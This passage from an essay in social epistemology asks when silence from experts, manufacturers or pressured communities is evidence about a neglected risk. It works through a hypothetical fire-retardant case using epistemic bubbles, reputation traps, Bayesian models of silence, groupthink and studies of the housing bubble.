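Levy argues that anyone who is justified in thinking the experts reliable is also justified in believing the first two. Belief in the third depends on how news travels, so he limits it. Climate scientists could revise their estimate of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 2.5–4 degrees to 2.45–3.98 degrees without any newspaper mentioning it. They could redate the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini by nearly a thousand years and most people would never know. So a layperson can't dismiss a video that makes either claim just because they hadn't already heard about it. Levy's principle protects beliefs about the broad outlines of matters central to public policy, which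 he considers the most important ones.

Anna's risk passes this limit easily. If marine scientists came to believe that a common fabric treatment threatened the world's food supply, she would hear about it. Her difficulty is with the first two beliefs. Levy has in mind objections to something experts already believe, such as an estimate of climate sensitivity. People who have published an estimate can expect objections and have reason to consider them. But no experts have published a view on whether the retardant starves plankton of iron. The essay may never have reached anyone whose job it is to answer it, and there may be no expert opinion for it to change. Marine chemists can be reliable about what they study, but that implies nothing about a claim none of them has considered.

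Levy's argument therefore seems right for established science but gives little help with a risk that no field is responsible for studying. He acknowledges that objections have to reach the experts, and that people can be wrong in thinking they have coverage, because it depends on how experts and the media actually behave. He also acknowledges that a person who dismisses a good objection to bad science may feel just as justified as one who dismisses a bad objection to good science. This fits the main idea of Goldberg's book, which Gerken's *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others* describes as the view that the reliability of a belief based on testimony depends partly on the speaker's mental processes.

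Joshi's demand for visible answers is too strict as a requirement, but it is still a useful test. A published answer shows that somebody considered the argument, whether or not Anna can judge the answer. For example, Bethe's reply to Dudley's warning about igniting the atmosphere showed readers who couldn't follow the physics that a leading physicist had considered the warning.

### Epistemic bubbles

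People often can't tell when their sources leave out something important. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen defines an epistemic bubble as a network that gives its members inadequate coverage because it leaves out relevant voices, perhaps by accident. He imagines getting all his news from intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics who follow opera, ballet and avant-garde art. Everything they told him would be true, but he might still not learn that his country was sliding into fascism. Each professor is a good source on the subjects they follow, so the fault lies in the network.

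The inference "I would have heard" is especially risky in a bubble. *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* (Hundleby, 2021) treats coverage as a special case of Douglas Walton's account of when people may close an argument. It is an extreme case because it lets someone dismiss a surprising claim with very little discussion. That saves a lot of time when the coverage is good. In a bubble, however, the person dismisses surprising claims from outside because nobody inside has mentioned them, even though those claims would reveal the gap in coverage.

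Scientific fields can form bubbles like this without anyone intending it. A marine chemist who reads the essay may assume that toxicologists would have raised the alarm, while a toxicologist assumes that marine chemists would have. Each then treats the other's silence as evidence, though neither has looked. If Anna writes to both and hears "somebody would have noticed", their replies give her no evidence about plankton. Nguyen similarly argues that a person who picks trusted friends because they favour the Paleo diet should not be much impressed when they all recommend it. Anna should likewise give little weight to agreement among readers who found the essay through the same website.

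Nguyen says bubbles are fairly easy to burst because their members have no particular reason to distrust an outsider they do hear from, whereas members of echo chambers have learned to distrust outside sources. A toxicologist in a bubble might change her mind after one conversation with a plankton biologist. But if the essay's writer has persuaded his followers that every toxicologist works for the manufacturer, a toxicologist's reply may only confirm what they think.

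### How US war planners left out fire

Coverage can fail even when well-funded experts study a subject for decades. *Whole World on Fire*, a book by Stanford researcher Lynn Eden, examines such a case. Fire did massive damage to Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. Yet for more than half a century, the US government planned for nuclear war with predictions that counted only blast damage, according to a summary of the book by CISAC, Stanford's security research centre.

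Eden argues that organizations build knowledge around the problems they have already chosen to solve. The US Air Force's doctrine was precision bombing, which requires knowing how much blast particular buildings can withstand, and the Air Force became very good at predicting this. Experts outside the military widened the gap between knowledge of blast and knowledge of fire, partly because the civil engineers who measured blast had higher standing than the engineers who studied fire. Planners ended up with precise figures for blast but none they trusted for fire, which they thought depended too much on wind, visibility and the time of year. They then kept leaving fire out because they lacked figures for it, while work on the blast figures continued because those were already good.

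The omission was large if Eden is right. Stanford FSI's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War* quotes her estimate that a nuclear firestorm "would extend two to five times farther than blast damage". If blast destroyed everything within 5 kilometres, fire would reach 10 to 25 kilometres and burn an area 4 to 25 times as large. Planners who ignored fire would underestimate the damage each warhead could do and ask for more warheads than their plans required, and Eden concludes that this happened.

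Peter Zimmerman, who had studied the effects of nuclear weapons since 1980, disagreed in his *Physics Today* review of Eden's book (Zimmerman 2005). He wrote that Eden had chosen a misleading example, a 100-kiloton bomb exploding at ground level at the Pentagon. A planner would normally explode it in the air, where the shock wave reflected from the ground strengthens the blast. The Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs exploded at about 1,800 feet for this reason. US damage maps of Hiroshima, he wrote, show that blast destroyed a far larger area than fire did, but the version in Eden's book leaves out the blast area. He also denied that anyone had hidden the effects of fire. Bethe had compared the effects of a 10-kiloton and a 10-megaton explosion in *Scientific American* in 1950, and nobody could reliably calculate mass fires until the 1980s. Zimmerman thought Eden had mistaken secrecy, pressure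 and ordinary government inertia for a conspiracy.

The two are closer than the review suggests. CISAC's summary attributes the omission to how organizations frame problems, which is much closer to inertia than to conspiracy. The Hiroshima map is also weak evidence about later weapons. That bomb yielded about 15 kilotons, and Zimmerman says that blast predominates up to perhaps 100 kilotons, while larger weapons are "primarily useful for their incendiary effect". The physics supports this. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of a bomb's yield, while in clear air the distance at which its heat can start fires grows roughly with the square root. Making a bomb a thousand times more powerful therefore multiplies the blast radius by about 10 and the ignition radius by about 30. So for the largest weapons, a plan that counted only blast left out what Zimmerman regarded as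 their main effect.

Better calculations could settle how large the omission was, if they compared the areas damaged by fire and by blast using the yields of the weapons in the US arsenal and the heights at which planners meant to explode them. The archives could show why planners left fire out. Zimmerman's explanation is better for the 1950s if the government paid for serious fire research and the results were too unreliable to use, while Eden's is better if it funded hardly any because the plans had no use for the results. A lack of methods for predicting fire damage can't explain the omission after the 1980s, since Eden and Zimmerman agree that such methods existed by then. A team led by the physicist Harold Brode had produced a model that fitted into the existing damage calculations, and planners came close to adopting fire predictions in the early 1990s but did not. This favours Eden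 for the later period, although inertia would have had much the same result.

In 2025 the US National Academies published a report on the environmental effects of nuclear war. Fire is important to that subject because smoke from burning cities could cool the climate. But an estimate of how much smoke a war would produce can't settle the historical dispute over whether target planners had good reasons for leaving fire out.

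On either account, the absence of fire from the war plans was almost no evidence that fire damage would be small. An outsider who read Bethe's article in 1950 could have known more about fire damage than the plans reflected. Despite his objections, Zimmerman praised Eden's examples of engineers who lacked knowledge that already existed elsewhere. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge, which collapsed in 1940, didn't allow for how it would respond to swirling air because structural engineers didn't use that kind of analysis at the time.

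Something similar could happen with the retardant. If regulators required a four-day algae test in iron-rich water, laboratories would learn to run it better and more cheaply. A chemist checking the compound's safety would then find many results, but none from iron-poor water. Anna therefore needs to ask how many experts there are and what their methods were designed to detect.

Coverage is probably good if:

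- somebody's ordinary work would produce the evidence, for example by measuring the compound in the open ocean every year;
- the same community has found similar dangers before, in less time than it has had for this one;
- the harm would show up early and on a small scale;
- several people who know both sides of the mechanism have met the argument independently.

It is probably poor if:

- the mechanism crosses fields that rarely read each other, and each assumes that another would have spoken up;
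- the catastrophe itself would be the first visible sign;
- the technology is newer than the time a careful study takes;
- the standard tests measure something close to the danger but would miss the danger itself.

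## Judging whether experts who noticed would have spoken

Anna now estimates that if the retardant were dangerous, there is a 28% chance that marine scientists would have noticed and that she would have found their report. This assumes that anyone who noticed would publish. If there is only a 50% chance of that, because a scientist might lose a grant or look foolish by doing the work, the 28% falls to 14%. She would then have an 86% chance of finding no report even if the retardant were dangerous. If that chance is 90% for a harmless retardant, finding no report lowers her confidence that the retardant is dangerous only from 10% to 9.6%.

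Such reluctance makes experts' silence less reassuring, but it isn't cause for alarm as long as they are even slightly more likely to warn about a real danger than an imaginary one. There is cause for alarm when an expert who would have liked to reassure people hasn't done so.

### Evidence that people keep to themselves

Joshi argues in *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure* (2022) that pressure not to share evidence against a claim is itself a reason to be less confident of the claim. Such a reason, which philosophers call a partial defeater, requires people to hold the belief less firmly than their own evidence would otherwise justify, but not to give it up.

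His main example is a dam that three engineers maintain. It supplies power and irrigation, and local politicians have staked their reputations on it, so criticism of it is unwelcome. All three engineers know that the builders used proper materials and that the structural engineering is sound. Each also knows one worrying fact that the others don't. One knows that the year's rainfall has been unusually high, another that the spillway has design defects, and the third that the outlet pipe has been poorly maintained. If all five facts carry equal weight, each engineer has two reasons for calm and one for alarm, and can reasonably conclude that the dam will hold. If they pooled what they know, they would have three reasons for alarm and two for calm.

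Suppose everyone starts at even odds of a collapse, and each fact doubles the odds for or against one. Each engineer would then put the chance of a collapse at one third, while anyone who knew all five facts would put it at two thirds. A resident of the valley, who hears only the two facts that the engineers are willing to repeat in public, would put it at one fifth.

An engineer who knows about the pressure can't tell whether her colleagues are also holding back bad news or whether she has the only piece of it. Joshi therefore says she should be less confident that the dam will hold, and perhaps suspend judgment, but should not conclude that it will break.

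His other example is a jar of 100 red and blue marbles. Someone shakes it, takes ten from the top and gets eight blue and two red. That is good evidence that most of the marbles are blue, even though 90 remain unseen. But if the red marbles are heavier, they tend to sink, and the sample is much weaker evidence. If the sample is fair, this draw is more than ten times as probable from a jar with 60 blue marbles as from one with 40. If a red marble is only a third as likely as a blue one to end up on top, the draw is less than twice as probable.

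If a red marble is only a tenth as likely to reach the top, the same draw favours the mostly red jar by more than two to one, because red marbles would rarely get there unless the jar held many of them. Joshi notes this possibility, which matters for Anna. A few experts who warn people despite having something to lose are stronger evidence than the same number would be in a field where they had nothing to lose.

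He also considers a magnet above the jar that pulls the red marbles up. If it exactly cancels their extra weight, the sample is fair again. Prizes for whistleblowers or newspapers looking for alarming stories might have this effect on warnings, though it would be hard to know whether the two forces balance.

### Whether pressure filters out bad ideas

One objection is that many suppressed ideas deserve to be suppressed. People weigh evidence badly and fall for conspiracy theories, so some pressure against spreading false claims may leave everyone better informed.

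Joshi replies that social pressure has no reliable connection with the truth. He draws on the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory of the "spiral of silence," which holds that people fear isolation, watch which opinions are gaining support, and go quiet when their own seem to be losing it. A loud, well-organized group can win this way even if it has neither a majority nor the evidence on its side.

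He also thinks people are better at judging evidence than at judging which evidence others shouldn't hear. Suppose Benazir has evidence for a claim, and Carol, who is sure the claim is false, presses her not to show it to Arturo, who has no opinion. Carol will probably judge arguments for her own side too leniently, a bias Arturo doesn't share because he has no side. Even if Carol is perfectly rational, she doesn't know what else Arturo knows, and Benazir's evidence might be convincing when combined with his. This seems especially relevant to a risk that crosses disciplines. A plankton biologist who discourages a chemist from publishing an odd measurement may not know that a toxicologist has the result that would explain it.

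Joshi makes an exception for genuine experts. If a small study links a vaccine to autism and much larger analyses have found no link, pressure on people not to spread the study can do good. But this pressure only helps if the experts can speak freely. He imagines a dictatorship called Utopia, where economists who report bad news disappear. The economists' optimistic graphs are weak evidence even if a visitor can find no error in them, though Utopia's meteorologists are as trustworthy as any.

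He proposes asking whether the pressure depends on the quality of the evidence. Researchers should criticize sloppy statistics, but punishing a rigorous paper for its conclusion hides evidence from the field. Most real cases are less clear, so as a rough guide he suggests being suspicious where members of the field are emotionally invested in the answer. By that standard Anna has little to worry about, since hardly anyone has strong feelings about iron uptake in plankton. But the guide doesn't cover financial interests. A chemist whose laboratory depends on the retardant's manufacturer may have no feelings about plankton and still have good reason to keep quiet.

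### The reputation trap

A field can also lack evidence because people never collect it. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, describes a "reputation trap", a subject with such low standing that anyone who approaches it with an open mind risks their own reputation. Outsiders avoid the subject, and colleagues discount whatever the people working on it say. Price, a philosopher, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. While planning it with the astronomer Martin Rees in 2012, he remarked that some of its subjects were thought "a bit flakey". They decided to use Cambridge's reputation to offset this, so that researchers could find out which neglected risks deserved attention.

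His case study is cold fusion. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that palladium filled with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, gave off more heat at room temperature than chemistry could explain. They attributed the extra heat to nuclear fusion. Most laboratories that tried to reproduce the effect failed, and respectable journals soon avoided the topic. A US Navy scientist recalled that researchers considered it "a career ender".

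Price objects that the dismissal became circular. Scientists ignored new positive results because they "knew" cold fusion was pseudoscience, and they "knew" this because the early attempts had failed, even though the new results cast doubt on what those failures showed. He accepts that reputation traps usually help science by keeping researchers on productive work, but he criticizes them in cases where wrongly dismissing an idea would have very bad consequences, such as missing a clean source of energy or a warning of catastrophe. He thought even a 5% chance that cold fusion was real would have justified serious attention.

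Besides reputation, there were scientific reasons to doubt cold fusion. *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015), a reply to an earlier essay by Price, pointed out that nobody had detected the gamma rays that such fusion should produce. Scientists at several universities looked again with funding from Google, and reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no evidence of cold fusion, though they had also failed to create the conditions that proponents thought most promising. Price had bet that at least one of two inventors would produce fairly convincing evidence of a working device within three years. He lost when three physicists judged that neither had.

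The trap did weaken. In *Gatekeeping*, Messinger, Metzler and Price (2025) describe a modest revival with government money in the US and the EU. *The Thunderbird Reactor* reports that this revival included a $10 million US programme in 2022.

In 2025 some of the Google-funded researchers published an experiment, again in *Nature*, in which an electrochemical cell loaded extra deuterium into palladium. UBC's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) reports that the extra deuterium raised the rate of fusion. But unlike the 1989 cells, the reactor also used a plasma, so the result doesn't vindicate Fleischmann and Pons.

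A reputation trap can therefore explain why evidence is missing, but it doesn't suggest what that evidence would show. Price arguably overlooked this in 2022, when he put at least 80% credence in a Japanese company's claims that it was producing large amounts of unexplained heat. To readers who thought they would have heard about such a success, he replied that journalists avoid the subject. His reply is fair about newspapers but weaker about customers, who would buy a working boiler whatever physicists thought of it.

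The concern about Anna's retardant has no reputation, good or bad, because few people have heard of it. The reputation of similar alarms could still hurt it if toxicologists are tired of scares about household chemicals.

### Pluralistic ignorance

Experts may also keep quiet because of pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group are systematically wrong about what their peers think. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) gives an early example from the psychologist Daniel Katz, who surveyed American college students around 1930. Most white fraternity members privately did not object to admitting racial minorities, but they consistently voted to exclude them because each believed that the others objected.

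In large groups, this often happens because the most visible members are unrepresentative. In small groups, it can happen even when people can see everyone. Confused students don't ask questions in a lecture for fear of looking stupid, but assume their classmates are silent because they understand. People also overestimate how clearly their own unease shows, so they think they look more worried than everyone else.

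Ten plankton biologists who each had a private doubt about the retardant could sit through a conference this way and leave reassured. Their silence would look like ten separate expert opinions, even though each biologist was partly reacting to the other nine. One person speaking up can sometimes end this. Joshi, in *Why It's OK to Speak Your Mind*, cites Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which a single dissenter made it much easier for others to dissent.

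In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024) anonymously surveyed professors about ten conclusions that others in their field had named as taboo, many of them about differences between groups. Professors who were more confident that these conclusions were true were more reluctant to share their views. Public discussion could therefore make the field look more united against the conclusions than it is. Tenured professors censored themselves as much as untenured ones.

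The survey doesn't show that the taboo conclusions are true. For each one, some professors were certain it was true and others were certain it was false. Only 470 of the 4,603 professors invited took part, and people who hide their opinions at work may also avoid surveys about them. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that senior scientists with secure jobs will speak up for everyone else.

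### Inferring what a silent source believes

The reasons for silence given so far apply to people who would suffer for warning others. A manufacturer, by contrast, has a reason to speak, since it would like to say that its product is safe. Young and colleagues used a Bayesian network to model how to reason about such sources. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that point to it.

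In their network, expertise determines whether a source knows the truth or has no belief. What the source then says depends on that belief, on the direction and strength of its bias, and on its accuracy constraints (how much it matters that it speaks accurately). A company that could face lawsuits for a false safety claim has high accuracy constraints.

| Bias | Accuracy constraints | Believes the claim | Believes it is false | Has no belief |
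|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, for the claim | High | Affirms | Silent | Silent |
| Strong, for the claim | Low | Affirms | Affirms | Affirms |
| Strong, against the claim | High | Silent | Denies | Silent |
| Strong, against the claim | Low | Denies | Denies | Denies |
| Weak | High or low | Affirms | Denies | Silent |

Let $H$ again be "this risk is serious", and let $Q$ be "the source says nothing when asked". Write $e$ for the probability that the source is an expert, $b$ for the probability that its bias is strong, $a$ for the probability that the bias is against $H$, and $c$ for the probability that accuracy constraints are high. The table then gives:

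$$P(Q\mid H)=e\,b\,a\,c+(1-e)(bc+1-b)$$

$$P(Q\mid \neg H)=e\,b\,(1-a)\,c+(1-e)(bc+1-b)$$

In each line, the first term represents the silence of an expert who would like to say something untrue but doesn't dare, and the second represents the silence of someone who doesn't know.

Suppose Anna asks the manufacturer whether the retardant harms plankton, gets no answer, and sets all four probabilities at 0.8. The probability of silence is then about 0.58 if the risk is serious and 0.27 if it isn't. That ratio of 2.1 raises her confidence that the risk is serious from 10% to 19%. If the person she asked is a receptionist and $e$ is only 0.2, the ratio is 1.1 and her confidence rises to 11%. If she asks a campaign group that is eager to announce a danger, so that $a$ is 0.2 and the rest stay at 0.8, its silence lowers her confidence to about 5%.

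Young and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. In Study 1, 325 British participants read eight dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about tax reforms. The politician was either the finance minister or a junior member with no role in finance. The question came either in Parliament, where lying was illegal, or from a journalist in the street. It was either whether the reforms had improved the nation's wealth or whether they had worsened its debt. Participants then rated what a listener should believe. A separate group of 49 people estimated the politicians' bias, expertise and accuracy constraints, and the researchers fed those estimates into the network.

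Its predictions accounted for 98.14% of the variation in the average ratings across the eight dialogues. That is an impressive fit, but there were only eight averages, and they don't show how much individuals differed. The model only partly fitted the results of Study 2, in which a worker wouldn't say whether a colleague had misbehaved. When the worker was the colleague's enemy, participants drew stronger conclusions from his silence if he knew less and had less need to be accurate, the opposite of what the model predicted. The researchers suspected that participants were allowing for loyalty among colleagues, but no version of the model they tried reproduced the result.

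Both studies measure how people interpret silence. Neither shows that real silences are informative, because the politician and his tax reforms were invented, so people's interpretations couldn't be checked against the facts. A test could compare how often products later proved harmful when their makers had refused to answer safety questions and when they had answered. The model also leaves out sources whose bias has shaped what they sincerely believe.

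### When a reassuring study is missing

The same reasoning applies to a study that a company would have liked to publish. Suppose the manufacturer would publish a reassuring study with probability 0.6 if the risk is not serious. If the risk is serious, it would do so with probability 0.1, perhaps because it ran a test too short to reveal the harm. The chance of finding no such study is then 0.4 if the risk is not serious and 0.9 if it is:

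$$\frac{P(\text{no study}\mid H)}{P(\text{no study}\mid \neg H)}=\frac{0.9}{0.4}=2.25$$

The missing study raises Anna's confidence from 10% to 20%. Finding one would have lowered it to about 1.8%.

These figures apply only if the company has had a reason to study the question, such as a request from a regulator or a large customer. If it has never heard of the mechanism, the chances of a reassuring study might be 0.02 and 0.01, and the ratio is then about 1.01. The same goes for a company whose lawyers forbid it to publish any safety research. So before Anna treats the missing study as a bad sign, she should find out whether this manufacturer publishes safety studies of its other products and whether anyone has asked it about plankton.

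### Signs of suppressed opinion

Anyone can explain away an inconvenient silence by saying that the experts are afraid to talk. To avoid this, Anna needs evidence of pressure other than the silence itself. Useful signs include:

- Anonymous surveys give different results from public statements by the same group.
- Experts begin to voice a concern after they retire or resign, and say that they held it earlier.
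- Researchers work on the subject under another name. A NASA physicist insisted that his team's fusion in room-temperature metal was "not cold fusion", although he had long been part of the cold fusion community.
- Journals refuse to send papers with one conclusion for review, but review papers of similar quality with the opposite conclusion.
- Contracts or secrecy rules stop the people with the best data from discussing it.

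Most of these have innocent explanations too. A retired toxicologist may have changed her mind or lost touch with the field, and a journal may have rejected a paper because it was bad. What people say once they are free to talk matters more than their earlier reluctance. If three retired toxicologists complain that their field is timid, Anna has learned something about toxicology rather than the retardant. She would have evidence about the retardant if all three, asked separately, described the same unpublished experiment in which plankton stopped taking up iron.

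## Testing for motivated reasoning among experts and among those who warn

An expert who knows of a possible danger may say nothing about it because of motivated reasoning, which means reaching a belief partly because one wants it to be true. Suppose a toxicologist at the retardant's manufacturer reads the essay and sees that her job would be at risk if it were right. She looks for a flaw, finds that the writer took one figure from a conference poster, and sincerely concludes that she can ignore the essay.

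Kunda argues in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. The bias enters when they search their memory for facts and rules that favour that conclusion, without noticing that they would have found different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion.

The toxicologist has heard the argument and sincerely thinks she has answered it, so asking whether she is honest won't help, though strong enough evidence might still change her mind. A liar, by contrast, knows that the retardant is dangerous and would probably protect himself from the consequences. An ignorant expert has never heard the argument and might judge it fairly if she did.

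In one of Kunda's experiments, participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the danger as serious. Men showed no such difference, though they presumably started with the same beliefs about caffeine. In a later experiment, people who had reason to dislike a study's result listed fewer strengths in its methods than other readers did. They still acknowledged some strengths, but rated them less highly.

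Evidence therefore limits how far people can fool themselves, but less so when there is little of it. Nobody has measured the compound in the open ocean, so the toxicologist has few facts to explain away. The essay's writer also has few to explain away if he would like the danger to be real.

### When denial spreads through a group

One expert's wishful thinking matters less if her colleagues correct it. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, uses an economic model to show when they would join in instead. It has five steps:

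1. The members of a group share a project, and all of them receive the same news about it, which is either good or bad.
2. If the news is bad, each member either accepts it or talks himself out of it.
3. Each decides whether to carry on with the project.
4. While they wait for the outcome, they feel hope or dread, depending on what they expect.
5. The outcome arrives. For each member it depends partly on his own decision and partly on everyone else's.

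Denial makes the wait for an outcome more pleasant but leads to a worse decision. Whether it is worthwhile for one member of a group depends on what the others do. If their denial makes a bad outcome worse, the truth becomes more painful to face and each member has more reason to avoid it. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". If their persistence helps even after bad news, as when optimistic players keep a losing team trying, the truth is easier to bear and each member has less reason to avoid it. Even then, someone who cares enough about feeling hopeful may ignore bad news whatever the others do.

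Suppose ten managers sell a product that they initially think is 90% likely to be safe. If they all keep selling it, each will gain 10 if it is safe and lose 10 if it isn't. Half of that gain or loss comes from his own sales and half from his colleagues'. The effort of selling reduces a manager's payoff by 1. Hope or dread before the outcome counts half as much as the outcome. Then they learn that the product is unsafe.

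| | Colleagues accept the news and stop | Colleagues deny it and keep selling |
|---|---|---|
| Manager accepts the news | 0 | −7.5 |
| Manager denies it | −1 | −7 |

If his colleagues stop selling, a manager who denies the news spends 1 on effort and later loses 5, but enjoys hope worth 5 in the meantime, so he ends up 1 worse off than if he had accepted it. If his colleagues keep selling, a manager who accepts the news loses 5 because of them and another 2.5 from dread. One who denies it spends 1 and later loses 10, but enjoys hope worth 4, so he ends up 0.5 better off than if he had accepted it. His hope is worth 4 rather than 5 because he knows that people in this group dismiss bad news, which leaves him only 90% sure that the product is safe. The same ten people could therefore all accept the news or all deny it, although denial leaves each of them 7 worse off.

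Write $q$ for the chance of good news, $\theta_H$ and $\theta_L$ for the project's value after good and bad news, and $\alpha$ for the share of a member's outcome that depends on his own decision. Both patterns are possible only if

$$(1-\alpha)(-\theta_L)>(1-q)(\theta_H-\theta_L)$$

The loss that others' denial inflicts on a member must exceed the chance of bad news times the gap between the good and bad outcomes. In the example, the loss is 5 and the product is 2. The weight people put on hope must also fall in a middle range, which in the example is about 0.46 to 0.6 times the weight they put on the outcome. Below that range everyone accepts the news, and above it everyone denies it.

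A greater danger doesn't reliably make people more realistic. If the possible loss in the example were 20, a manager among deniers would do better to acknowledge the danger, and the shared denial would end. But Bénabou shows that when people's fates are more closely tied, worse news can push a realistic group into denial.

The model fits the manufacturer's staff fairly well, since they would all suffer if the company kept selling a product that later ruined it. Bénabou notes that Enron's employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in the company's stock, and most never sold it even though they were free to. The model fits university plankton biologists less well, because finding the danger could make a biologist's career.

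It also does not establish how often groups behave this way. Bénabou knew of no formal study of motivated thinking across a whole firm or market, and relied on case studies and official inquiries into disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*.

### What mortgage managers did with their own homes

In 20 large US metropolitan areas, house prices doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Many people later suspected that the managers who packaged home loans into securities had seen the crash coming. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* by examining how such managers bought and sold their own homes, because even a manager whose bonus rewarded optimism at work had good reason to be realistic about his own house.

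They compared 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference with two groups who had less reason to know about housing. The first was 400 analysts who followed large companies other than homebuilders. They worked for similar financial firms and also earned more during the boom. The second was 400 lawyers who didn't specialize in real estate, matched to the managers by age and location.

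If the managers had foreseen the crash, they should have sold homes in 2004–2006, or at least avoided buying more, but they did neither. In 2005, for every 100 homeowners in each group, the managers made about 12 purchases of second homes or more expensive replacements, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. The gap with the analysts remained after adjustments for age and for owning several homes, while the gap with the lawyers was not statistically significant. The gap with the analysts was wider in Southern California than in New York, where the boom and crash were smaller.

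Cheng and colleagues also compared each person's results from 2000 to 2010 with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they started with. On that measure, the managers did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts. Managers who sold mortgage securities did about 6 points worse than those who bought them.

This is good evidence against the idea that mid-level managers generally knew about the coming crash and concealed it. "There's little evidence that these bankers anticipated the broad crash in housing," Cheng says in Tuck School of Business' *What the Bankers Knew*. Some may have bet against housing in ways that property records don't show, though such bets were hard to make. Others may have distrusted loans to risky borrowers but expected prices in their own neighbourhoods to hold.

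The study shows that the managers were mostly sincere, but doesn't show why they were wrong. They may have wanted to believe in rising prices or made an ordinary mistake. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that even someone who rationally considered all the available information might have missed the bubble. The poor results of those who sold the securities suggest a motive, but optimists may have been more likely to take that job.

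A better test would compare the managers with people who knew as much about housing but had less reason to be optimistic. In a preliminary draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that real estate lawyers did better with their own homes than the managers did. We would expect this result if the managers' interests had distorted their judgment. But the published article doesn't include this comparison, so the result deserves little weight.

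Top bank executives may have known more. In *Anticipating the Financial Crisis*, Peydró, Akin and Marin (2016) studied US bank insiders' sales of shares in their own banks between early 2005 and early 2006, just before house prices peaked. Banks whose top five executives had sold more shares had lower stock returns in the crisis. A one-standard-deviation increase in these sales predicted a return 7.33 percentage points lower, or 13.33 points lower at banks with above-average exposure to real estate. Sales by middle-ranking officers and independent directors did not significantly predict returns. In the published version, Akin and colleagues (2020) add that executives at riskier banks sold more shares without reducing their banks' exposure to real estate.

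The two studies are compatible. An executive can know that his bank is taking dangerous risks without expecting house prices to collapse across the country, and middle managers can miss what their superiors suspect. For Anna, this means that when a company is silent about a risk, people in one office may sincerely believe there is no problem while people in another know about it and say nothing.

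### Why a motive doesn't make the risk more likely

Suppose Anna finds good evidence that toxicologists would rather not discover that the retardant is dangerous. Their silence then becomes weaker evidence that it is safe. If half of those who noticed a real danger convinced themselves there was none, the effect would be the same as if half kept quiet out of fear, and the silence would lower her confidence that the retardant is dangerous only from 10% to 9.6%. If toxicologists would dismiss every alarm, whether true or false, they would be silent whether or not the retardant was dangerous, and her confidence would stay at 10%.

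Discovering the motive gives her no reason to raise her estimate above 10%. The manufacturer profits from the retardant whether or not it harms plankton, so the motive would exist in both cases and its likelihood ratio is 1. Similarly, learning that an alibi witness is the defendant's brother weakens the alibi, but it isn't evidence that the defendant was at the scene.

Motivated behavior can be evidence of danger if it depends on what people have learned. In Bénabou's model, people deny bad news only after they receive it. If the manufacturer's laboratory measured the compound in seawater every year and stopped after one set of results, Anna should become somewhat more suspicious. If it had never measured the compound, she would learn much less, because people also avoid information before they have any bad news. Some refuse HIV tests, for example, because they fear the result.

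It is also hard to show that somebody's reasoning is motivated. Kunda describes an early study in which smokers found the US Surgeon General's report on smoking less persuasive than nonsmokers did. The smokers may have wanted to disbelieve it, but they may also have thought smoking was fairly safe before they read it. Similarly, a toxicologist who has seen thirty scares about household chemicals prove unfounded has a good reason to doubt the next one, regardless of who employs her.

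People also tend to be selective about whom they accuse. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan notes that even expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. He calls this humbling, unless our own motivated reasoning lets us see it only in people who disagree with us. If Anna dismisses the toxicologists as biased, she should at least ask what the essay's writer stands to gain.

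### The motives of people who warn

He might gain readers, research money, and a reputation for foreseeing a catastrophe. He might also gain a sense of mission, which can be hard to give up. These motives make his essay weaker evidence that the retardant is dangerous, but they don't show that it is safe. Anna's confidence in the danger should fall towards what it would have been if she had never read the essay.

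Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and it includes people who work on existential risk. Writing from inside the movement, Zhang (2021) argues in *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism* that motivated reasoning is most likely where people have ideological reasons to expect a certain answer, seldom find out whether they were right, and rarely hear from respected outsiders who disagree. Zhang thinks the movement has all of these problems. People who warn about rare catastrophes are especially unlikely to find out whether they were right, because if the catastrophe never happens, the warning may have been a false alarm, or the danger may have been real and people were lucky to escape it.

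Small biases can add up to a large one. Zhang quotes a consultant who had analysed whether a new medical device was worth its cost. Rereading the paper about ten years later, the consultant found choices that slightly favoured the device at almost every step. Each was reasonable by itself, and the journal's reviewers had noticed nothing. If an estimate of a catastrophe's probability multiplies ten factors and each is 20% too high, the result is about six times the true value. A chance of 1 in 6,000 would then look like 1 in 1,000, enough to meet Anna's threshold for a serious risk.

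Anna could receive a distorted picture even if nobody's reasoning were biased. Suppose 100 chemists honestly estimated the danger from the retardant, and some guessed too high and others too low. Those who were most alarmed would be more likely than the rest to write an essay. Zhang makes the same point about cryptocurrency, where the people who start companies and promote the currencies are mostly those who already expect prices to soar.

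Zhang reasons that if motivated reasoning is common, errors in an organization's estimates should mostly favour the conclusion it wants, and more careful analysis should usually lower its estimated impact. Several cases fit this prediction. A researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy questioned people whose careers the advice group 80,000 Hours said it had changed, and some gave the group much less credit than it had claimed. An outside reviewer also estimated a noticeably lower value for ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

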